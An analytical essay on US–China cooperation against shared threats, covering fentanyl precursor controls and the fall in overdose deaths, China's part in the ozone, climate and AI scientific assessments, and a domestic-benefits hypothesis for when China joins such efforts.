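The table shows American overdose deaths. The totals for all drugs are government estimates reported in *US drug overdose deaths drop for 3rd consecutive year* (Becker's Behavioral Health). The opioid figures through 2024 are final counts from *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, and the 2025 figure is an estimate from the CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). About nine in ten opioid deaths in 2024 involved synthetic opioids such as fentanyl.

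| Year | Overdose deaths, all drugs | Overdose deaths involving opioids |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 110,393 | 81,250 |
| 2023 | 107,966 | 79,002 |
| 2024 | 81,313 | 53,772 |
| 2025 | 69,973 | 44,564 |

US overdose deaths fell further to 66,937 in the year to April 2026, still more than 180 a day, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026).

The two governments explain the epidemic differently. Washington calls China the world's largest producer of many of the precursors and has urged it to act more aggressively. CCTV News emphasizes American demand, calling the United States the largest producer and consumer of fentanyl-type drugs. It also points out that many publicized joint cases began with an American request. It credits China's strict drug laws for the difference between the two countries, and mentions a network that monitors sewage from nearly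 5,000 treatment plants in 365 Chinese cities.

Each account blames one country and leaves out the other's part. Chinese companies would have no illegal trade in precursors if nobody bought fentanyl, but American demand did not force them to supply Mexican gangs. The claim that the United States is the largest producer of fentanyl can be true only of medical fentanyl, because the illegal drug comes mainly from Mexico.

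### From the 2019 ban to the 2023 summit

Chinese laboratories once made much of the finished fentanyl that reached the United States. They could evade the law by slightly altering the molecule to make a new drug that was not on any list of controlled substances. In 2019 China closed this loophole by controlling all fentanyl-type drugs as a class.

Production then moved to Mexico, where criminal groups made the drug with precursors from Chinese companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). The ban did not reduce the American supply. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of American drug seizures involving fentanyl rose from 12 percent in 2018 to 29 percent in 2022, while the opioid death rate doubled. COVID-19 and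 the restrictions that came with it explain some of those deaths, up to 49 percent of the increase in 2020 by one estimate that Dasgupta cites.

In August 2022 China suspended cooperation on drug control as one of its countermeasures over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It agreed to resume the work fifteen months later, when Biden and Xi met in California. In return, the Biden administration made a concession on a separate issue. It lifted trade restrictions that the United States had imposed on the Chinese police ministry's forensic science institute in 2020 over human rights abuses against Uyghurs.

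China then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more synthetic substances, a step it had previously resisted. A joint working group began meeting in 2024. According to the White House (2024), one meeting included China's police and commerce ministries and customs service, and the US Treasury, postal inspectors and Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Investigators have to follow chemicals, parcels and payments, and no single agency handles all three.

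China's embassy in Washington says that between October 2023 and August 2025 the Chinese government shut down 286 companies, made more than 500 delete information on chemical sales and removed about 160,000 advertisements. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, but if they are right, the crackdown outlasted Biden's presidency and continued through the tariff war of April 2025. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some companies had left the business since 2023, but that sales of controlled chemicals continued and were "not much trouble".

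### Tariffs and export permits

Trump began with a tariff, whereas Biden had offered China a concession. He imposed it on Chinese goods over fentanyl in early 2025 and soon raised it to 20 percent. In March, China published a report on its efforts against the fentanyl trade, and its foreign minister complained that the United States was responding to goodwill with tariffs. Trump halved the tariff after Xi promised at Busan in October to halt the flow of precursors. This lowered the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 57.6 to 47.6 percent, according to Deseret News (2025).

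In November 2025 China began restricting exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It added three in May 2026, the month Trump visited Beijing, and two more on September 22, two days before Xi's visit to the White House. Exporters now need permits to send these 18 chemicals to the three countries, according to the Associated Press's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (2026). Because the controls cover only those destinations, a seller might still send the chemicals through a fourth country.

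The US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February 2026. China added five chemicals after that, so the tariff cannot be the only reason it cooperated. But China still wanted to extend the trade truce and avoid new tariffs.

Police cooperation grew as well. The FBI and China's police ministry set up a working group on drugs in January 2026. In February American and Chinese officials discussed pill presses, online advertising and illicit finance as well as precursors, according to the DEA (2026). In August Chinese police arrested 21 people in a joint case and seized precursors that China had not yet listed, though the case involved synthetic cannabinoids, not fentanyl. CCTV News treats the seizure as an advance because it shows that police can pursue a chemical before regulators control it.

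Both governments now present their cooperation on drugs as a success. The results agreed at the September 2026 summit included "visible" achievements in drug enforcement. When the presidents met in Shenzhen that November, Xi said cooperation against narcotics had produced positive results and Trump said the same about fentanyl, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

### Why American deaths fell

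The White House credits its own policies for the fall in deaths, but Mann (2026) points out in *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* that most of the decline came under Biden. By the table's estimates, annual deaths fell by about 26,700 in 2024 and 11,300 in 2025.

In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and four colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that there had been a supply shock, a sudden fall in the availability of fentanyl. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* reports that they thought restrictions on precursors were the most likely cause. Dealers who run short of a drug often dilute it instead of raising the price. Petrova reports that the average purity of fentanyl powder seized by American authorities fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 11 percent at the end of 2024. The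 number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.

Users noticed a shortage too. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter counted the threads on a Reddit fentanyl forum that contained the word "drought". It appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1 percent) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (about 3.6 percent) between July 2023 and October 2024.

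The researchers looked to China for an explanation because Canadian opioid deaths also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Police action against Mexican gangs should have had little effect on Canadian traffickers, who make their own fentanyl, but both groups use Chinese precursors. According to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, the DEA also reported signs in its 2025 assessment that Mexican cartels were having difficulty obtaining some key precursors, and said that some Chinese suppliers had grown wary of selling them abroad.

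But American deaths began falling months before the November 2023 summit, while China's cooperation was still officially suspended. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the study, suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of Brookings is sceptical, because relations were tense and Beijing would have wanted to publicise any enforcement.

In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by comparing the same purity figures with deaths in each region of the United States. If purity drives deaths, deaths should rise and fall with it.

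| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purity of fentanyl powder, national | +101.6% | −54.7% |
| Fentanyl death rate, Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Fentanyl death rate, Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| Fentanyl death rate, South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| Fentanyl death rate, West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

In the first period purity doubled, yet deaths fell everywhere except the West. These percentages compare single months, so one unusual month could distort them. The team therefore also compared monthly changes. They first removed the trend from each series, because any two things that fall over the same year will look related. While purity was rising, they found a meaningful link between purity and deaths only in the West, and it was modest. They then compared deaths with inflation and consumer sentiment, which do not directly cause overdoses. Before they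 removed the trends, both correlated more strongly with deaths (0.63 and −0.73) than purity did in the *Science* paper (0.37).

The purity figures have a flaw that weakens both studies. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on large wholesale seizures, which are usually purer than the drugs users buy, so part of the rise in purity and of the later fall may reflect which samples the agency tested. The purity data are therefore poor evidence both for a shortage and for the claim that deaths did not rise with purity. Dasgupta and colleagues also had no regional purity figures, and their two periods lasted only 15 and 12 months. They show that the national figures cannot prove a supply shock, but one may still have occurred. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found falling levels of fentanyl in patients' urine, which is some evidence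 that does not depend on seizures.

They also question the Canadian comparison. Opioid deaths in Toronto peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, while the fentanyl there remained strong until early 2024. A shortage may have sped up the later decline in deaths, but it can hardly have started that decline.

Dahlen and colleagues measured supply differently, by the share of drug seizures that involved fentanyl. They estimated that the fall in this share, from 28.8 to 23.2 percent, was associated with only 9.2 percent of the fall in opioid deaths. But they counted seizures as involving fentanyl regardless of its concentration, so their estimate misses any effect of dilution and may well be too low for supply as a whole.

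Overdose deaths may also have fallen for several other reasons. Governments and charities distributed more naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and expanded treatment. Some users switched from injecting to smoking. There may also be fewer users. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of people with an opioid disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and a model published in 2022 that predicted deaths would peak in 2023. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal see the pandemic deaths as a temporary surge, which may have killed many of the people at greatest risk, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

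Reuter told EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, that he saw little sign of falling demand, since prices had not dropped. But level prices don't rule out falling demand, because prices can stay level if supply and demand fall together. A shortage probably contributed to the decline in deaths after mid-2023, and Chinese enforcement is a plausible cause of the shortage, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many lives that enforcement saved.

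### Help as something to sell

Suppose that China loses 3 by policing its chemical companies and gains 0.5 at home, while the United States gains 20. China would be 2.5 worse off if it acted without compensation, but any compensation between 2.5 and 20 would leave both countries better off. China can therefore ask for much more than it loses. It can also threaten to stop policing, which would leave it 2.5 better off and the United States 20 worse off. In 2008, by contrast, China would have lost a great deal of money by carrying out a threat to dump its American bonds.

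A tariff instead penalizes China for refusing to help. If the United States imposes a tariff that costs China 4 and offers to lift it in return for help, China loses 2.5 by helping and 4 by refusing. This works only if China believes that the tariff will end if it helps and continue if it doesn't. Trump kept half of the fentanyl tariff after the Busan meeting, and the Supreme Court later removed the rest regardless of what China did.

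A government that trades its help for concessions has reason to deliver it slowly. Speaking of promises to Washington in general, former Chinese foreign ministry official Shen Weizhong said China would no longer keep its side "all at once" but "step by step", according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China announced controls on 13 chemicals, then three, then two, each around the time of a summit, which fits that description, though regulators may also have been responding to traffickers' new recipes. Trading help for concessions also favours measures officials can count, such as arrests and listed chemicals, over those that save the most lives.

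China's help can still save lives, whatever its motive. If Chinese measures accounted for only a tenth of the fall in overdose deaths in 2024, they prevented about 2,700 deaths that year. But help given in exchange for concessions can stop when the two governments quarrel over something else. The suspension of cooperation in 2022–23 may have led to more deaths, but deaths began to fall before it ended, so its effect is unclear.

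Traffickers may also bypass China. The Cato Institute points out that precursors also come from India and Myanmar, and laboratories can switch to other opioids made from different chemicals, such as nitazenes. PBS (2026) reported that an American laboratory had identified 23 new drugs in less than five months of 2026, compared with 27 in all of 2025. The laboratory was also watching cychlorphine, an opioid that may be up to ten times stronger than fentanyl. Washington will have to bargain for Beijing's help again if Chinese companies supply the ingredients for the next drug, but Beijing will have much less to offer if the ingredients come from elsewhere.

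## China in scientific assessment bodies

Washington and Beijing give different accounts of what caused the fentanyl epidemic. On ozone and climate, however, both have sent scientists to international panels that review the evidence for all governments. Supporters of these panels hope that governments will find it easier to act together if they agree on the facts. China's record gives that hope only limited support, and the United States has begun to leave the climate panel.

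### How experts might change a policy

The best-known version of the argument comes from Peter Haas, an American political scientist who studied pollution in the Mediterranean and then the agreement on CFCs. A minister facing a technical problem often cannot tell which policy would serve the country, so asks specialists. If specialists from different countries share methods and standards of proof, they will give their governments similar answers. Haas called such a group an "epistemic community". Its members gain lasting influence when they take posts in ministries, or when officials get used to consulting them. A government that wants to reject their findings then has to overrule its own advisers.

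On this account, experts need positions in their own governments as well as a published report. Haas found that Mediterranean governments did most against pollution where scientists had gained positions in the administration. A rival explanation is that a government's interests may change first, leading it to promote experts who agree with it.

Better information is also not always enough to make a government act alone. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 3, and its government believes the cut would spare it damage worth 1. If a panel convinces it that the cut would spare it 2, the government still loses 1 by acting alone. It would act whatever others did only if the panel convinced it that the figure was above 3.

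Shared science can still limit what a government can dispute. After China's delegates praised the *Nature* paper on CFC-11 in 2018, for example, they could not easily deny that somebody was making the gas.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years in light of new evidence. Separate panels assess the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. Governments can suggest experts, but the scientists write the summary of the atmospheric assessment, and governments do not vote on its wording.

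UNEP's *Report of the Third Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) shows how scientific assessments informed treaty decisions. At the meeting, held in Nairobi a week after China joined the protocol, the scientific panel's chair, Robert Watson, said that satellites and ground stations had found faster ozone loss than earlier measurements showed, over the middle as well as the high latitudes. He said his colleagues would finish a full assessment by December so that governments could use it to amend the treaty in 1992. Governments amended the treaty that year and moved the industrial countries' deadline for ending CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

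At the same meeting, China's delegate praised the 1990 amendment for tightening the controls and providing money to developing countries, and said that China had drawn up a three-year plan with help from a UN expert group. The summary of his speech includes no finding about the ozone layer. Several other delegations replied that the Multilateral Fund would now have to grow, and UNEP's executive director put the new total at $200 million for 1991–1993.

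This fits the earlier evidence that China joined when the money became available. Its scientists had been studying ozone depletion for seven years by then, so it had not stayed out through ignorance. The experts with the most influence in Beijing may have been those who worked out how to replace the chemicals and what that would cost.

### Who controls the wording of a climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. They agree on the outline of each report. Governments and some scientific and other organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among the nominees. The authors write the chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors. Every government present has to accept each sentence,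 though the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters.

A government that has accepted a sentence in this way cannot easily call it foreign propaganda later. But the same rule lets governments weaken findings they dislike. In April 2007, Chinese and Saudi delegates objected to the words "very high confidence" in a finding that climate change was already affecting nature on every continent, and the published sentence gives no level of confidence.

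One of the two co-chairs of the working group on physical science has been Chinese for every major assessment, starting with the one published in 2001. Ding Yihui co-chaired that one, Qin Dahe the next two, Zhai Panmao the one after, and Zhang Xiaoye the one now in preparation.

### Whether the science moved Beijing

The dates rule out the simplest form of the rival explanation, that China sent its scientists only once it wanted to limit emissions. China was helping to lead the scientific reviews by 2001. That was eight years before Copenhagen, where it still refused a binding target, and thirteen years before it promised a peak in its emissions. It may have sent its scientists partly to watch over the text, and the 2007 episode suggests that its diplomats did so.

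The scientists did not necessarily change the policy. In 1998 the government moved the office that coordinated climate policy from the national weather service to the economic planning commission. Under Haas's mechanism, the scientists should instead have gained influence as the evidence grew. Officials seem to have decided that the planners should handle a subject with such large consequences for coal and industry.

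Events in 2007 fit Haas's account better. Qin Dahe was co-chair of the IPCC working group and, for part of the year, head of the weather service, so a leading member of the expert community held high office. In June, four months after his group's report appeared, China published its first national programme on climate change. But the programme relied heavily on an energy-efficiency target that the government had adopted in 2006, when it was worried about energy supply and cost. The report may have given the government a reason to describe an energy policy as a climate policy.

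Economic modellers had a clearer role than climate scientists. The Tsinghua–MIT study of 2014 gave Chinese officials a rough estimate of what it would take to stop emissions rising by 2030. But Beijing had begun announcing the modelled measures almost a year before the study appeared. Such research is useful because it helps a government choose among policies once it has a reason to act, but this is a smaller role than Haas claimed.

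China's long resistance to limits on HFCs supports the same conclusion. Its delegates argued that the gases belonged in the climate talks, which more or less conceded the science, but agreement about what the gases did to the atmosphere could not settle who should bear the loss.

Participation probably had some effect over thirty years. It trained Chinese scientists and made it awkward for Beijing to deny climate change outright. But the evidence for a larger effect is weak, since domestic motives can explain the timing of the main policies at least as well.

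### The American departure

The theory fits the United States less well than it fits China. The United States helped create the IPCC in 1988, under Reagan, and has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. It has given about $67 million, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union.

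In March 2025 the panel's member governments met in Hangzhou, China. The Trump administration reportedly refused to let American officials attend, and the United States missed a plenary session for the first time. It also missed the next one, in Lima that October, and contributed no money to the panel that year. NASA ended its contract for the staff who support the working group on cutting emissions. It also abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, the group's American co-chair.

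Trump's January 2026 order to leave the IPCC confirmed a departure that was already well under way. The IPCC is not based on a treaty, so a government leaves by staying away and not paying. The panel decides by consensus among the governments present, so as things stand the United States will have no say over the wording of the next reports.

American scientists are still taking part, although their government has left. It nominated no authors for the current assessment, but Americans were nominated through other channels, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions across the three working groups. An alliance of American universities is raising money for their travel. The reports will suffer less than one might expect, but the alliance cannot commit the US government to a finding.

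Haas could fairly answer that his mechanism depends on experts holding office, and that the administration removed them. But the mechanism then looks fragile, because a president can abolish an adviser's post much more easily than he can repeal a law. The United States also cut its funding for the panel in 2017, during Trump's first term, and later restored it, so this withdrawal may not be permanent either. For now, the panel's largest funder has left despite decades of shared assessment.

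### Two reviews of AI

AI now has two international assessments. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Each government invited to the summit could nominate one adviser. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the report names Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China and Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, for the United States.

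The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. China was still among the nominating countries, but the United States was missing. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to its content or were just retreating from international agreements in general.

China's presence commits it to little. The government advisers gave only technical feedback, and the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so the report's section on loss of control is not evidence that Beijing agrees with it. Chinese experts also had a fairly small part in the writing. Of the 33 writers listed besides Bengio, one, Kwan Yee Ng, works for a Chinese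 organisation, Concordia AI. Two of the 24 senior advisers are at Tsinghua University.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a broader remit, which includes jobs, education and human rights but excludes military uses. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) reports that the two Chinese members on the final list are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing. The United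 States also has two members.

The UN General Assembly adopted the terms of its AI panel without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026, the United States demanded a vote on the panel's appointments, which passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Philippine Inquirer reported. China voted in favour, as Desmarais (2026) notes, and asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue".

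| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing experts | Nominate authors | Nominate advisers, who do not write the report | May nominate candidates; General Assembly appoints the list |
| Who settles the summary | Governments, line by line, with the authors | Independent writers and the chair | The panel |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |
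| China in 2026 | Takes part | Has a nominee | Voted for the appointments |
| United States in 2026 | Withdrawing | Has no nominee | Voted against the appointments |

The United States objected to the panel, but the same month it endorsed the Delhi Declaration, a nonbinding joint statement on AI from a summit in India, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). It seems to object more to an institution with a continuing mandate than to a joint statement.

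When governments designed the panel, they disagreed about how close they should be to it. Developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide it, and richer countries strongly opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the piece and negotiated for the developing countries, warns that scientists who are completely cut off from governments may produce findings that no government uses. The American worry about political influence is also reasonable, but it applies less to this panel than to the IPCC, where Chinese delegates can hold up a sentence.

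A good argument for keeping governments out of the drafting is that reports can be finished faster, though no government then has to endorse the findings. The panel's first report, in July 2026, found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years, so a report written on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems no longer in use.

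The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with the technology. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its lengthy coverage of the warning shows at least that Beijing does not object to people hearing it. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared that these would politicise the evidence.

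Governments discussed the report in Geneva a few days later. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Meanwhile, China was setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai that month.

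AI safety experts in China have gained something closer to the foothold that Haas described. In February 2025 they got a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of the safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment observes that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks while promoting AI as a source of economic growth. The association may be helping its members influence Beijing, or Beijing may have wanted China to be represented among the foreign institutes. As with the climate scientists, we cannot tell which from the association's existence alone.

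## Domestic benefits as an explanation of when China joins

Domestic benefits seem to have influenced Beijing more than shared science did. China joined the Montreal Protocol once the Multilateral Fund would pay its costs, and it kept building solar farms while refusing to discuss the climate with Washington. One hypothesis that would explain both is that China joins an effort against a shared threat when joining benefits it domestically.

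### When joining pays

Written as a condition, the hypothesis is that a government acts if:

domestic benefit + side payments + others' response > cost

Domestic benefit is what the country gains at home from its own action. It includes co-benefits, such as cleaner air, and the country's share of any reduction in the threat. Side payments here include penalties the country avoids by joining, such as a trade ban. Others' response is the value to the country of actions that other countries take only because it acts.

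Suppose a government expects a threat to do 100 units of damage to its country. Acting would cost 10, prevent 3 units of damage and bring cleaner air worth 4. The benefits total 7, which is less than the cost, so the government declines. Aid worth 2 would raise the total to 9, which is still too little. But if a neighbour will act only if this government does, and the neighbour's action would prevent another 5 units of damage, the total with aid is 14 and the government joins. If the neighbour is going to act anyway, the 5 doesn't count, because the country would get that benefit without joining.

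A government can greatly fear a threat and still decline to join an agreement, because it weighs only the damage that its own decision would prevent. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) gives an example. Before China joined the protocol, a spokesman for its environment agency said that the Chinese would "suffer the most" if the ozone layer broke down, since they were a fifth of the world's people. But he said China would keep producing ozone-depleting chemicals because the call for modernization was "so irresistible".

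India was offered the same fund as China and faced the same threat of a trade ban, but according to Pfluger, it was much more reluctant to join the treaty. Two-thirds of the Indian users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses, which the government hardly knew how to find, and the environment ministry thought a phase-out would be costly and unpopular. China had refrigerator exporters to protect, and its environment agency expected to gain authority by running the Fund's projects. India eventually joined, so the payments and the ban could make up for a smaller domestic benefit.

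### Clean air

Climate policy is the best test of the hypothesis, because China has done a great deal without a binding treaty or much outside money. In January 2013 the smog in Beijing became so thick that people called it the "airpocalypse". The government responded with a "war on pollution", which *Chinese Global Environmentalism* (Wang, 2026) credits with marked improvements across the country. The government had reason to worry about public anger, since environmental protests had grown by 29 percent a year between 1996 and 2011.

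Burning less coal reduces both greenhouse gas emissions and air pollution. Coal accounts for about 70 percent of China's greenhouse gas emissions and more than half of its emissions of fine particles (PM2.5), according to *The evolution of climate governance in China*. Air pollution still causes 1.4 million premature deaths a year in China, and about 80 percent of them are linked to these particles (*Substantial differences in source contributions to carbon emissions and health damage*).

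The estimated health gains to China from cutting carbon emissions are large. *Air quality and health co-benefits of China's carbon dioxide emissions peaking* models a path that would limit warming to 1.5°C, with China's emissions peaking before 2030. Under a sustainable development scenario, this path would avoid about 118,000 deaths from fine particles in 2030 and 614,000 in 2050. On an easier path, to 2°C, the health gains in 2050 could exceed the costs by $393 billion to $3,017 billion.

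Other, less favourable estimates suggest that the health gains from cleaner air would not cover the full cost of the carbon cuts China would have to make. *Health Co-Benefits of Environmental Changes in the Context of Carbon Peaking*, a review, cites a finding that by 2030 better health would offset only 18 to 62 percent of what the power sector spends to meet China's Paris pledge. *Uncovering the differentiated impacts of carbon neutrality and clean air policies* found that after 2030, cutting carbon in Beijing, Tianjin and four nearby provinces would cost more than the health gains are worth.

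Even these estimates may overstate the clean-air motive, because a government can clean the air without cutting carbon. Suppose that closing a coal plant would bring cleaner air worth 4, but filters costing 1 would bring 3 of that. With filters available, closing the plant adds only 1 in cleaner air and saves 1 on filters, so the co-benefit is 2, not 4. *Pathways of China's PM2.5 air quality 2015–2060* attributes China's recent improvement mainly to such "end-of-pipe" controls and projects that their gains will mostly run out by 2030. After that, China will probably need deep carbon cuts to bring most people's exposure below 10 micrograms per cubic metre (the national standard is 35). The smog of 2013 was therefore a weaker reason to cut carbon than it seems, but clean air should become a stronger one in the 2030s.

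### Energy security and the new industries

China has little oil and gas of its own, and this year's closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed how damaging that can be. *Climate Change in China's Governance* (Wu, 2024) identifies depending less on foreign energy and catching up in green technology as two prominent practical motives of the leadership. But energy security also favours coal, because China has plenty of it. This helps explain why China builds coal plants and solar farms at the same time, which would make little sense if its only aim were to limit warming.

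The industrial motive is now probably the strongest. The figures below come from Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth* (2026).

| China's clean-energy sectors in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the economy | 15.4 trillion yuan ($2.1 trillion) |
| Share of GDP | 11.4%, up from 7.3% in 2022 |
| Investment | 7.2 trillion yuan, about four times that in fossil fuels |
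| Electric vehicles produced | 16.6 million, of which 3.4 million were exported |
| Solar power added in China | 315 gigawatts |

Carbon Brief calculates that without the growth of these sectors the economy would have grown by 3.5 percent instead of 5 percent. This probably overstates the effect, since some of the workers and money would have found other uses, and the total includes railways and hydropower, which China would want in any case. But electric vehicles, batteries and solar power make up two-thirds of the total, and a government that had promised growth of around 5 percent had a strong reason not to let them shrink.

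Much of this benefit results from earlier policy. China passed a renewable energy law in 2005, when its solar and battery industries were small, and an estimate that year of its gains from climate action would have missed most of what it earns today. *The Politics of Climate Policy in China* similarly criticizes analysts who treat national interests as fixed, because domestic reforms can change what a country counts as its interest. Domestic benefits may therefore be a better explanation of why China continues to act on climate than of why it started.

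### Telling the motives apart

A solar farm cleans the air, saves fuel, supports a factory and slows warming, so it is hard to tell from the farm alone why it was built. Some researchers have therefore interviewed the people involved. *The evolution of climate governance in China* draws on interviews, including with experts who took part in the decision to aim for carbon neutrality by 2060. It concludes that co-benefits led to the creation of China's first climate department in 2008, when cutting emissions for its own sake brought the government little credit.

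The interviewees instead thought China's leaders set the 2060 target because they wanted a new way to show that they governed well. The Trump administration was blaming China's political system for the pandemic, growth was slowing, and young Chinese cared about the environment. *Legitimacy-seeking* (2023) argues that the search for approval at home and abroad drives China's climate policy in general, and notes that China stayed in the Paris Agreement when Trump's first withdrawal gave it a chance to leave. Wu also considers the motives mainly political, since climate policy lets Xi appear as a far-sighted thinker, but Wu doubts that these motives would have become so closely tied to the climate without international pressure.

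Events since 2023 allow a rough test of whether politics was driving China's emissions cuts. Wu saw signs that the leadership was losing interest. In July 2023 Xi said that China alone would decide the pace of its cuts, and by June 2024 official media had reported no meetings of two high-level groups on carbon and the environment under their new leaders. If politics had been driving the cuts, emissions should have risen faster. Instead, they stopped rising in March 2024. By then, cheap solar power and electric cars seem to have mattered more than the leadership's attention, although a slower economy must have helped.

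China also promises less than experts expect it to do. In CREA's *China's Climate Transition Outlook 2025* (2025), a survey of climate and energy specialists, 99 percent were confident that China would meet its 2030 targets. According to REGlobal, an energy news site, 69 percent expected it to beat its 2035 target at least in part. A government acting mainly for praise would have promised more, unless it cared more about avoiding the embarrassment of missing a target.

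None of this rules out concern about warming. In a survey described by Dialogue Earth, Chinese respondents saw little risk from climate change to themselves or their families but a high risk to the nation, and those who saw a greater national risk gave more support to the government's climate policy. Leaders may share that concern, but it is hard to find a large decision that depended on it.

Other countries' responses also seem to have mattered little to China. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed the evidence that fear of free-riding holds climate policy back and found it weak. They tested two predictions, which Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) summarise in *Comment*: governments should match each other's policies, and should do nothing without a treaty that limits free-riding. China's record contradicts both, since it did not slow its climate efforts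 when the United States left the Paris Agreement. But the first prediction is doubtful. In a prisoner's dilemma a government holds back whatever the other does, so a failure to match does not show that the dilemma is absent.

Making a pledge conditional on what other countries do may not draw much of a response from them. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges raised public support in other countries for ambitious policy.

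### The other threats

The condition fits most of China's record on the other six threats.

| Threat | What China stood to gain or lose | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Payment for its costs; access to export markets | Joined when the payment was on offer |
| Nuclear theft | Safer stores and American know-how; possible loss of weapons secrets | Cooperated at civilian sites, refused at weapons sites |
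| Epidemics | Training and laboratories; reporting an outbreak harmed trade and careers | Took the help, but was slow to report SARS and COVID-19 |
| Terrorism | American endorsement of its case against Uyghur militants | Cooperated without joining the fighting |
| Financial collapse | Exports, jobs and the value of its American bonds | Spent heavily and did not dump the bonds |
| Fentanyl | Little at home; concessions from Washington | Helped, stopped and helped again as relations changed |

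Domestic benefits do not easily explain China's help with the reactors in Ghana and Nigeria. China may have earned something by making the new fuel, but taking back two old cores brought it no obvious gain at home. The burden was small, so a small benefit would have been enough, and China, having designed the reactors, would not want thieves to get uranium from one. China's decision to send medical workers to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic is harder to explain this way. Both cases make more sense if Beijing values its reputation, as Zhao and Ortolano found it did on ozone.

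### What would prove the hypothesis wrong

The main weakness of the hypothesis is that, after a government acts, somebody can always find a benefit and say that it must have outweighed the drawbacks. If a good reputation counts as a domestic benefit, the condition fits the reactors and the doctors, but it would also fit almost anything else China might do.

The remedy is to decide beforehand what counts as evidence. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) does this for the related theory that free-riding explains weak climate policy. Larger countries keep more of the global benefit of their own emissions cuts, so if the theory is right, they should have higher carbon prices, other things being equal. Researchers can check this against actual carbon prices without having to know governments' motives.

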